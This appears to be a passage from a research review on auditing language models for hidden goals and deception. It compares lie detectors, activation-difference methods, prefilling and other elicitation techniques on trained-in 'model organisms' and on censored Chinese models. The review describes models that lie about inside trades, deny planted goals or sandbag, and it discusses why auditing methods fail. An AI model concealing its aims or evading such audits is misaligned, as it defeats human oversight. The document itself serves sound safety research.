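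A widely used test from Scheurer and colleagues illustrates the difference in content. The model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If the model makes the trade, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A model that lies is hiding something already in its prompt, so a tool that lists the words active inside the model would probably find the tip whether the model was about to confess or lie. The auditor needs to find the decision to conceal the tip, and success at extracting hidden words is poor evidence that a tool can do that.

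Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that timing matters because models can take on different personas in different contexts. If only one persona would cause harm, a probe might find nothing while another is active. This may be less of a problem in the most dangerous cases. Cooney and colleagues argue that a model would probably need to be aware of its goal in many contexts to carry out a complicated plan over many conversations without getting caught. An auditor would then have more chances to find the goal in use, although a model that waited for one rare opportunity would give the auditor fewer.

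The difference in denial affects the two methods that worked best on the secret-keeping models, prefilling and user persona sampling, because both exploit the limits of a learned habit. Sheshadri and colleagues recognise that a model that confesses freely poorly represents one that conceals its aims, and they trained their targets to resist questioning. But more such training may only make the habit harder to break, without giving the model a reason to hide anything.

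A secret can also be harder to confirm if the model never reveals it, because researchers then have less reason to think the model holds that belief, as Smith and colleagues point out. They suggest using beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender, which affects how the model translates. This helps, but it limits the test to secrets with visible side effects.

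Two of the remaining differences have already caused problems in experiments. Unlike the small auditor in the secret-keeping work, the AuditBench agent didn't know what kind of secret to look for, and it often failed to use good evidence. Activation oracles did significantly worse when researchers could not train them on a safe original. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* addressed adaptation and found that audits of secret-keeping models can be misled.

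These differences are good reasons to doubt particular results, but they don't prove that nothing transfers. No method depends on every assumption in the table. For example, prefilling doesn't need an unmodified model, and a lie detector doesn't need the secret to match a word in the vocabulary. Much of the column on strategic deception is conjecture, because researchers have so few cases to examine.

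### The missing examples

Smith and colleagues argue from this shortage that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception. They don't claim that detectors will fail on it. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label, and to label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

Someone who knows a creature's desires and actions can often work out its beliefs, and any two of these can often reveal the third. With animals, either the beliefs or the desires are usually easy to guess. A dog wants food, for example, so its behaviour around an unattended plate shows whether it thinks anyone is watching. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In an ordinary conversation, the model's only actions are its words, so there is no separate behaviour to check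 them against.

Researchers can try to provoke deception with a scenario, but if the model treats the scenario as a test or a piece of fiction, a false statement in it may not be an attempt to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark and asked for the most probable job of the person who wrote them. Gemini very often answered "AI safety researcher" or "AI engineer", which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

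The chain of thought is a better source of labels when a model writes down its intention to deceive. But researchers who label responses this way have to count any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector that reacted only to words about deceiving would then score very well but be useless on a model that left its plans out of its chain of thought.

Training a belief into the model doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, but Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that the model doesn't always come to believe the claim, especially when it is implausible. Researchers therefore still have to check what the model believes, with much the same methods they would use on any other model.

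Newer studies have mostly worked around the difficulty. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* labels its examples by the model's visible behaviour and describes its signals as predictors of behaviour, without claiming that they reveal intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition.

This argument is stronger against the claim that a detector has been shown to work than against the hope that one will. Machine-learning methods often generalise beyond their training examples, and Smith and colleagues accept that deception detectors may do so too. But a developer would want evidence that a detector generalises before halting a model's release because of its alarm, especially if there were no other sign that something was wrong.

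The existing model organisms are also a biased sample. Researchers build them because they can't find the dangerous cases by watching how models behave, but they mostly check that an organism has the intended fault by watching its behaviour. The organisms that pass this check are ones that behavioural methods can catch, unlike the models people worry about, so a black-box method's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on those models. White-box success should count for more, because nobody chose the organisms for having readable activations.

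This selection argument counts most heavily against the best results on the secret-keeping models, because those came from prefilling and user persona sampling, which are both black-box methods. But the advantage it gives white-box methods is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a belief one method can detect may generally be easier for other methods to detect too. They selected the lies in their study by looking for the hidden belief in the chain of thought, and they attribute the chain-of-thought detector's top performance among the detectors they tested partly to this selection. If beliefs that are readable in the reasoning also tend to be readable in the activations, the selection would have inflated the probes' results too.

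### Partial transfer

How far a result transfers depends partly on why researchers built the model organism. A worst-case organism is deliberately made harder to deal with than any real model is expected to be. One example is a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A method that succeeds on a true worst case should also succeed on real models.

A natural model organism comes from a small, realistic change to ordinary training, and it can show how a fault might arise. For instance, researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. A constructed organism has the feared property because researchers trained for it directly, for example by training a model to scheme. Nobody would train a useful model that way, but researchers can study how the organism behaves.

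The secret-keeping models are constructed and simple, and they look easier than strategic deception in nearly every row of the table, so a method that finds their secrets may still miss harder ones. Those who expect partial transfer therefore take failure more seriously than success, since a method that can't find a simple secret is unlikely to find a well-hidden one.

Cooney and colleagues reach a partial conclusion in a different way, by distinguishing a strong hope for lie detection from a weak one. The strong hope is to make confident claims about a model's beliefs, which they consider far out of reach for current methods. They still find the weak hope plausible, which is that lie detection can provide one useful signal among many.

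Auditors have reasons to look for both a harmful goal and a model's belief that it has one. Audits are meant to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly. Auditors would then have to look for the goal itself, and even a rough signal would help. The belief matters too, because a single dangerous action might be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat. Evidence that the model also believed it had a harmful goal would be a stronger sign that it would try again.

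A simple calculation shows why the same detector can satisfy one hope and not the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having some goal. A detector catches 31% of lies and passes 99% of honest answers, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it flags the denial, the chance that the model is lying becomes:

(0.20 × 0.31) / (0.20 × 0.31 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.89

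If it doesn't flag the denial, the chance becomes:

(0.20 × 0.69) / (0.20 × 0.69 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.15

An alarm would be well worth investigating, but no alarm lowers the chance of a lie only from 20% to 15%. The detector would have to catch about 79% of lies to lower that chance to 5%.

Both figures assume that the detector performs as well on strategic lies as it did on the organisms. The strong hope requires researchers to justify that assumption. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team builds lying models and another tries to detect the lies. The catch rate would be a safe estimate only if the first team's lying models were at least as hard to detect as real ones. That team would have far less computing power and data than the developers of the most advanced models, and nobody knows how much that would weaken the test.

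A numerical example illustrates the claim that failure on trained-in secrets is more informative than success. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working on strategic deception. If trained-in secrets are easier to detect in every respect, any method that works on strategic deception will also work on them. Suppose 70% of the methods that don't work on strategic deception still work on trained-in secrets. Success on trained-in secrets then raises the chance that the method works on strategic deception from 20% to only 26%, while failure lowers it to zero.

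But this depends on the trained case being easier in every respect. If a model denies its secret by reflex, without believing that the denial is false, detection may be impossible because there is no lie for a lie detector to find. The right-hand column of the next table adds a 30% chance that the organism lacks this belief, in which case every method fails on it. All the figures are invented to show the effect.

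| Chance that the method works on strategic deception | Organism certainly holds the belief | 30% chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After success on the organism | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After failure on the organism | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Failure is now much weaker evidence against the method. Smith and colleagues make the related point, without numbers, that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception might miss the reflexive kind.

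Many existing organisms may not believe what they are supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available organisms and found only limited evidence that the models held such beliefs. For three of the families, including AuditBench, the makers had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. The makers of another of these three, a set of models made to do badly on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a detector that classifies such a model's denial as honest is correct.

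Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism that might hold a belief in one context but not in another. When the prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model answers questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the prompt describes a free customer, it behaves normally. The model denies having this goal to both kinds of customer. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. The researchers suggest that the persona free customers meet may not, in some sense, believe it has the goal.

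They explain their weakest result similarly. The probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths, but much better once the conversation contained an example of the model underperforming. The model may not have represented the belief until the example supplied it.

These explanations are plausible, but a researcher could excuse almost any failure by saying that the belief must have been absent. Hollinsworth and colleagues supported theirs with activation oracles, which are an unproven way of reading beliefs. An auditor also may not care why the probe detected nothing. Someone who tested the Bird Labs model only as a free customer would still have missed a goal that it pursues with businesses.

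Trained-in secrets can be harder to detect for other reasons too. Many organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that Cooney and colleagues found to have limited ability to report on itself. They also found that detectors generally did better on more capable models when those models lied on instruction. If that trend holds for other kinds of lie, a method's failure on an old model might be weak evidence of how it would do on a newer one.

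A detector's success on a model organism can also be misleading. If the organism has no belief that contradicts its denial, a detector that flags the denial must be responding to something else, such as a trace that narrow fine-tuning left in the model's activations.

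## Whether narrow training makes secrets unrealistically easy to find

Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace because its examples have so much in common. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 invented documents about baking cakes. The model can predict all of them slightly better by making cake-related words more likely at every token, regardless of the preceding text. Because every document is about cakes, this shortcut doesn't worsen its predictions during training. The shortcut persists when the model later processes a news report or a legal contract. A researcher who also has the original model can run both models on the same contract and subtract one set of activations from the other. Most of what the contract contributed cancels out, and the bias towards cakes remains.

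A model that began to conceal something during long and varied training might lack the traces that narrow training leaves. A method that depends on those traces could therefore find trained-in secrets but miss strategic deception.

### What the comparison reveals

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher can learn this way. They studied 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice on subjects such as medicine and investing, and six played the Taboo game. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

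The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of web text that had no connection with the training. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, subtracted, and averaged:

δⱼ = average of (h_trained − h_original) at position j

This gives five vectors for each organism. Two tools, the logit lens and Patchscope, then turn each vector into words. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, so the model's next token tends to name what the vector represents. For the cat-loving model, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of organism.

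The researchers also used the vectors for steering. They multiplied a vector by the largest factor that still left the text coherent, then added it to the organism's activations at every token while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism trained on risky financial advice produced a sales pitch for high-growth stocks instead. Steered answers closely resembled the training data, which the method had not used.

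Minder and colleagues checked that they weren't reading too much into these clues by giving them to an investigating model, GPT-5, and asking it to describe what the organism had been fine-tuned for. GPT-5 received the token lists, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 requests. In some runs it could also send prompts to both models. A second model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the description identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

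| What the investigator could use | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Without the activation differences, the investigator did far worse, even with ten times as many prompts. The exception was Taboo, where it still did well because the models' responses refer openly to the game they are playing.

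The comparison did not require the exact model from which the organism was trained. For ten false-fact organisms, the researchers instead subtracted the activations of the pretrained model, before it had been trained as an assistant. The difference then reflected all the ordinary post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the investigator's grades did not get significantly worse. The small amount of late training on one subject had affected the difference more than the far larger amount of varied training before it.

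Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training by itself. Models adapted to a professional field fell in between. The technique might therefore still catch a secret added to a finished model by narrow fine-tuning, but it is much less promising for detecting an aim that emerged during ordinary training.

### Why the trace appears, and what mixing does to it

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns something that helps on its training data and hurts elsewhere. They tested this by removing the trace while leaving the rest of the model's activations alone:

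h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_trained, where P = δδᵀ / |δ|²

The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ. The altered activation therefore has the original model's value along δ and the trained model's values in every other direction.

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Removing it made all three tested models worse on the training documents, and made the Qwen and Llama models better on ordinary web text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but replacing its values along unrelated directions with the original model's did about as much harm. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

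One remedy is to add text about other subjects to the training data. The team kept the 40,000 training documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of training documents and web text, no investigator averaged above 2.

But when the smallest addition reduced the trace in the Llama model to the level of the untrained model, the Llama model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other models showed the same trade-off to a lesser extent. The belief may therefore seem better hidden partly because the model has only half learned it.

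Cywiński and colleagues met the same problem. The first draft of their comparison of recovery methods reported strong white-box results on the Taboo model, but they withdrew those results as unrealistic and diluted the model's training data with chat unrelated to the secret. With the diluted data, the logit lens and SAE descriptions rarely led the auditor to the secret word when the auditor demanded it directly. The first draft therefore made white-box methods look much more effective than the revised version did.

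The episode also shows that the problem affects methods that don't subtract one model from another, because the logit lens and the SAE in that work were applied to the secret-keeping model alone. Even after the extra chat, the logit lens still doubled the auditor's success when the model was giving hints and so had to use the word.

### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

Neither case shows whether an organism became harder to interpret because the trace was gone or because the behaviour was weaker. The same doubt applies to the differences between AuditBench's training recipes, since AuditBench didn't check that every recipe produced the behaviour equally strongly.

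Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 organisms, each with one of three harmless behaviours. The first set gives eight pieces of false advice about cakes, such as baking them at 450°F. The second favours Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third brings up submarines when discussing military matters. Most are versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published all its training data, and the rest are versions of Gemma 3 1B.

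OLMo's developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. Because the data was published, Szablewski and colleagues could integrate the behaviour into this stage. They repeated it after rewriting or adding pairs so that the better answers showed the behaviour. These pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. The other six methods apply further training to the finished model, using preference pairs, example conversations or invented documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

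The two approaches differ greatly in how concentrated the training is. The integrated submarine model was trained on roughly 7,000 pairs about submarines, scattered among about 385,000 pairs. The other version was given only submarine pairs after ordinary training, and it reached a similar strength of behaviour with 368 of them, at four times the learning rate.

The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate to match the models, then measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts. The integrated OLMo models showed it in 30.6% of replies for cakes, 11.5% for Italian food and 80.5% for submarines, compared with 3.2%, 3.0% and 20.7% for the untouched model. All the other versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one, except two cake models trained on documents, which showed the behaviour slightly less often. The behaviour almost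 never appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because an investigator could often guess the behaviour of the OLMo versions from ordinary replies.

They then tried to identify each behaviour with four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents things between layers. All four used the difference between the organism and a version from before the behaviour was trained in. The prompts for the oracle and for steering had nothing to do with cakes, food or war, so these two methods had to detect a behaviour that the organism wasn't showing at the time.

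The activation oracle gave the clearest results. The table shows how often a model correctly identified the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions, without knowing it beforehand.

| Organisms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models alone | 10.8% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
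| Distilled from models given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distilled from integrated models | 4.8% |

In a further experiment, the researchers made each distilled model by fine-tuning a clean model to imitate the replies of an organism built on the other base model. The distilled models showed the behaviour about as often as the organisms they imitated, but the oracle's accuracy on them averaged only 16.3%.

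This is surprising, because many of the copies were trained narrowly, only on replies to prompts about their one subject, yet the oracle could read little from them. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data make organisms easier to detect partly because the data have an unnatural style. A copy learns from text in which a model shows the behaviour but otherwise writes normally, so it doesn't pick up that style. However, distillation doesn't always make the behaviour hard to find. Copies of a model that had only been prompted to show the behaviour were often easy to read, although some of them also revealed it in ordinary conversation.

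### No reliable ranking

How hard integrated training makes a model to read, compared with the other recipes, depends on the method used to read it. With the oracle and steering, the integrated version was hardest or second hardest in nearly every comparison. If that held for every method, and it always came first, researchers could rank the other recipes against it, but the logit lens results don't show the same pattern. The next table gives the share of the logit lens's probability that fell on words relevant to the behaviour, using the better of OLMo's last two layers.

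| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| Later preference training, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Later preference training, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | excluded |
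| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

Training on unmixed conversations gave the most readable submarine model by a wide margin, but it ranked fifth out of seven for both cakes and Italian food. The integrated version was the least readable for submarines and the second most readable for Italian food. Many of the smaller values are within noise, so their exact order means little. The large values still show that a researcher who tested the logit lens only on the unmixed submarine model would have greatly overestimated how well the method works.

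Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably help either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Minder and colleagues, who saw a clear drop with a tenth as much unrelated data in proportion to the rest. Their models sometimes learned less when the data were diluted, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training until the behaviour was equally strong, which may partly explain the disagreement. Both teams used false facts about cakes, but their other behaviours differed, and the Lottery models learned from far fewer examples.

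The submarine models were harder to read when the researchers rebuilt them with wholly synthetic conversations and pairs, though the margins varied widely. Moving from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests the other effects weren't just luck, but the team had the resources to check this only for the cake models.

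Removing the original model had the largest effect. For the unmixed submarine model trained on conversations, the logit lens put 68.7% of its probability on relevant words when applied to the difference between the models, but only 0.0012% when applied to the trained model alone. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare with, so results that depend on subtraction may be a poor guide to how an audit of one would go.

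The sparse autoencoder (SAE) results show how fragile such findings can be. In July, *The Model Organism Lottery* covered 54 models and counted SAEs among its four methods, according to the team's summary. By October the team had dropped SAEs from the main results. To estimate how often an irrelevant feature might look relevant, the researchers had scored each model for a behaviour it didn't have. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models scored above that baseline, and only slightly. On prompts about military matters, all five submarine models did, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose such prompts.

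All these experiments used models of about a billion parameters, which are probably too small for sophisticated deception. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the basic effect isn't limited to small ones. Nobody has yet tested whether large models vary as much from one training recipe to another. A more serious limitation is that none of the Lottery models conceals anything. Nobody trained them to deny their behaviour, and an auditor who happened to ask for a cake recipe might see it at once. The experiments test whether methods can identify a behaviour while the model isn't showing it, which is only part of finding a secret and doesn't involve lying.

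### Damaged and forgetful models

Narrow training can also make an organism behave strangely in general, which gives an auditor clues unrelated to the secret. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests on models from AuditBench and two other collections. Almost all had less consistent preferences than the models they were trained from, and many followed instructions less well, even when they still did well on a standard general-knowledge test. One AuditBench model built on Qwen used its reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before the training, and sometimes filled it with stray tokens.

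Several AuditBench models also recited their training documents, which describe the fictional model PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 replies from the Qwen versions without mentioning PRISM-4 in the prompt, and 15.2% referred to it or its fictional makers. In a sample of 300 replies that did so, 41% had no connection with the request, and about half of those presented the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. By that estimate, roughly 3% of all replies revealed the secret without being prompted by the request, so an auditor could find it by asking enough questions on any topic.

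Readers of the post disagreed about how serious the problem is. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the reasoning sections were probably damaged because the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format. The same person said that AuditBench's main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter called most of the evidence weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and because predicting web text is a poor test for a chat model. This commenter still agreed that the behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be in a hard test of auditing.

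The recitation is the more troubling finding, and other researchers report similar leaks in many public organisms. In a comment on the same post, a team of independent researchers describes a simple way to exploit these leaks. An auditor has the organism write many completions, then ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. The top-ranked completions often reveal the behaviour, and sometimes reproduce training examples word for word. According to the team, an auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench behaviours on average. The team doubts that a model deceiving people of its own accord would leak in this way, so it worries that success on leaky organisms will mislead developers about how well their tools work.

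Trained-in secrets can also be easy to erase, which is a problem for any method that retrains the suspect model. One such method tries to make a model more honest by fine-tuning it on examples where an assistant gets a general-knowledge question wrong and then admits it. When researchers applied this method to a reproduction of the side-instruction model, confessions rose from 0.6% to 58.5% on prompts that contained a hidden instruction. However, the retrained model followed only 8% of those instructions, down from 81%, so most of its confessions were to something it had not done. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

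Training on ordinary chat was enough to cause the forgetting, even without honesty training. Five hundred chat examples reduced the same behaviour to about 8%. After 4,000, a Taboo model said its forbidden word in 175 of 200 conversations designed to bring it out. Researchers who test honesty training on an organism therefore have to check that it still has its secret afterwards, and count a confession only when the model has just done what it confesses to. An aim that a model used across many tasks might be much harder to erase by accident. If so, honesty training could work on the organism but have no effect on the aim.

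### Whether better test models would solve the problem

Supporters of the detection methods can reply that these faults are in the model organisms and don't show that the methods fail. Researchers now know several ways to build better organisms. They can mix in unrelated data, insert the behaviour during ordinary post-training, distil it from another model, and check for general damage before publishing.

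The evidence supports this as far as the construction of organisms goes, since each of these changes has made at least some of them harder to read. But no recipe yet does so reliably, and according to the summary of the July version, integrated training doesn't fully solve the problem. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on many kinds of organism, matched for strength of behaviour, and giving little weight to a result from any single one.

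The reply is weaker as a defence of the methods. If only the test models were flawed, the methods' scores should not fall as the models improve. But the activation oracle's accuracy fell from an average of 41.1% across all the directly trained models to 10.8% on the integrated ones, and Minder and colleagues' investigators did badly once half the training data were unrelated. In both cases, much of the earlier success seems to have depended on how the researchers trained the models.

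This concern applies most to methods that look for a behaviour the model isn't using, in unrelated text, especially by subtracting the original model. It applies less to reading activations while a model is using its secret, since the logit lens still worked on the Taboo model's hints after the team diluted its training. It also can't explain the success of prefilling and user persona sampling, which don't read activations and worked on models trained with plenty of unrelated chat.

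Model organisms can also be hard to read without being realistic. Distilled models are easy to make and hard to read, so they could serve as worst-case organisms in the sense of *Three types of model organism*. But they are not natural ones, because nobody expects strategic deception to arise from training a model to copy another model's outputs.

Researchers can avoid some of this by studying faults that developers introduced unintentionally. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) examined OLMo 2's preference training, the stage that Szablewski and colleagues altered to plant their behaviours. The method compares activation-difference vectors for test prompts with those for the training pairs to find which pairs cause a given behaviour. It revealed that the model complied with dangerous requests when the user added harmless formatting instructions, a habit nobody had planted. Removing the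 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, and reversing which answer was preferred in those pairs reduced it by 78%. Activation differences can therefore reveal unintended effects of ordinary training. But the method searches the training data, which an outside auditor would rarely have, and the model was doing nothing to hide the habit.

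## Concealment that no researcher planted: censored models

Asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, usually gives a false answer. In one reply, it claimed that the Chinese government had always protected and promoted those traditions. It occasionally answers such questions truthfully, so it has the information. No safety researcher trained it to conceal anything. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used this behaviour to test methods that other researchers had mostly tried on models trained to conceal something.

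The concealment in these models comes from a developer's own training of a working product, so a method that succeeds on them can't be relying on traces left by a researcher's narrow fine-tuning.

### Ninety questions and their reference facts

The team had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, using ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. A refusal earned 50 points out of 100 and a falsehood earned fewer, so this favoured questions the model answers falsely over ones it refuses. The falsehood rates below are therefore higher than they would be for randomly chosen questions on these topics.

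To establish what a truthful answer would contain, the team had GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answer every question 20 times. Other models split its answers into single claims and checked them, leaving more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about the 2008 arrest of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, one reference fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

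The main tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Each model answered every question ten times under each method. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty and recorded which reference facts the answer stated, omitted or contradicted. The honesty score measures both completeness and accuracy, so a short but true answer can score badly.

### Getting the models to state the facts

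Several of the methods were also used in work on trained-in secrets. The team tried prefilling, in which they turned the question into the start of a statement and let the model finish it. They also tried steering, which added a direction computed from contrasting honest and dishonest examples to the model's activations. In another method, they had the model write the user's next message, beginning with an objection to the model's first answer.

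In the text completion method, the auditor removes the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's and gives the model a plain document to continue. The document that worked best was a mock transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question, a commentator criticises the reply, and a system called "Unbiased AI" begins to answer. In the example answers method, the prompt starts with 16 of the model's own correct replies to unrelated factual questions. Honesty training fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant truthfully says whether its previous reply was honest.

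The table gives the average honesty score and the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one reference fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Prefilled answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
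| Model writes the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Text completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Example answers | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

No method removed all the falsehoods. The smaller model's lowest falsehood rate, 14.9%, is misleading because it came from very short user messages that the model wrote, which stated only 8.6% of the reference facts. Text completion was the most consistent method, with the second-highest honesty score on both models. Honesty training had the highest honesty score on the smaller model, but on the larger one it did little better than a simple instruction to be truthful.

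Stopping a model from refusing doesn't make it honest either. The team also tested versions of the models from which other developers had removed the activation direction associated with refusal. The smaller model's refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of its answers containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. For the larger model, that share fell to 23.4%.

An auditor can also ask a question repeatedly and combine the answers. Over ten answers, the smaller model stated 26.5% of the reference facts more often than it contradicted them, and honesty training raised this to 73.2%. The training data was unrelated to the censored topics, so the model must have already known the extra facts.

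The strongest black-box methods also worked on much larger models. Text completion raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6 and reduced the share of its answers containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's rate. Example answers raised the score to 76.9. On Qwen3.5-397B, text completion raised the score from 27.1 to 75.6, but example answers raised it only to 50.5.

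Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of these methods work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the prompt with random chat also raised honesty scores notably, which may account for most of the benefit of the example answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, helped too, but the benefit disappeared when the team had a DeepSeek model rewrite the answers. The original answers may therefore have taught the models a less censored outlook along with ordinary chat.

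Fine-tuning affects trained-in secrets differently from censored knowledge. Ordinary chat training made the side-instruction model lose the hidden behaviour, because researchers had added the behaviour and its concealment in one short run. In a censored model, the facts probably come from pretraining, and the censorship was added afterwards. More training can then weaken the censorship while leaving the knowledge intact. It might not so easily separate an aim from its concealment if the two had developed together.

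### How the ranking of methods changed

An auditor who chose a method based on the results for secret-keeping models would have chosen a poor one here. Having the model write the user's turn worked best in Cywiński and colleagues' direct tests, but on the censored models it gave lower honesty scores than using no method.

| Method | On trained-in secrets | On censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the user's turn | Best on the secret-keeping models | Lowest honesty score on both Qwen3 models |
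| Prefilled answer | Above 95% on two of three secrets | Small gains |
| Examples in the prompt | Little help | Best on Qwen3-32B, strong on larger models |
| Text completion | Best AuditBench result when another model wrote the openings | Strong on every model tested |
| Steering towards honesty | Reduced the AuditBench agent's success | Moderate gains |
| SAE features | Very good for gender, weak for the other secrets | No clear benefit |
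| Added noise | Little help | Little help |

Casademunt and colleagues give practical reasons why having the model write the user's turn failed. The smaller model tended to stop early. The larger one usually went past the end of the user's message and wrote another assistant reply, which was still censored. The method may also have failed because a user asking about Tiananmen needn't know the answer, whereas users know their own gender, which gives a model writing as the user an obvious reason to mention gender.

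The methods that carried over best take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering questions. Text completion does this most thoroughly, and it also did well on AuditBench. Prefilling carried over too, but with a much smaller effect. Adding noise worked poorly in both settings.

The two studies are only roughly comparable. Cywiński and colleagues measured how often a small auditor model could name one secret, whereas the censorship study graded how complete and accurate the target model's answers were. The secret-keeping models were versions of Gemma and Llama, and the censored ones were mostly versions of Qwen. Methods with similar names also differed. The examples that failed on trained-in secrets showed an assistant breaking promises of secrecy, while the ones that worked on censored models were correct answers to factual questions.

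The starting points differed too. Without any method, the auditor almost never named the Taboo word in the direct tests, while Qwen3-32B already stated 44.9% of the reference facts in an average answer, so a small improvement may mean different things in the two studies. The ranking of methods also changed between the two Qwen3 models, so a difference of one or two places between the studies means little. Differences in measurement are a much weaker explanation for the user's turn falling from first to last, but this fall doesn't show whether the cause is the type of secret, the model or the exact wording.

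### Detecting the false answers

To test lie detectors on the same models, Casademunt and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, stated more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated at most half of the facts. They left out all other answers.

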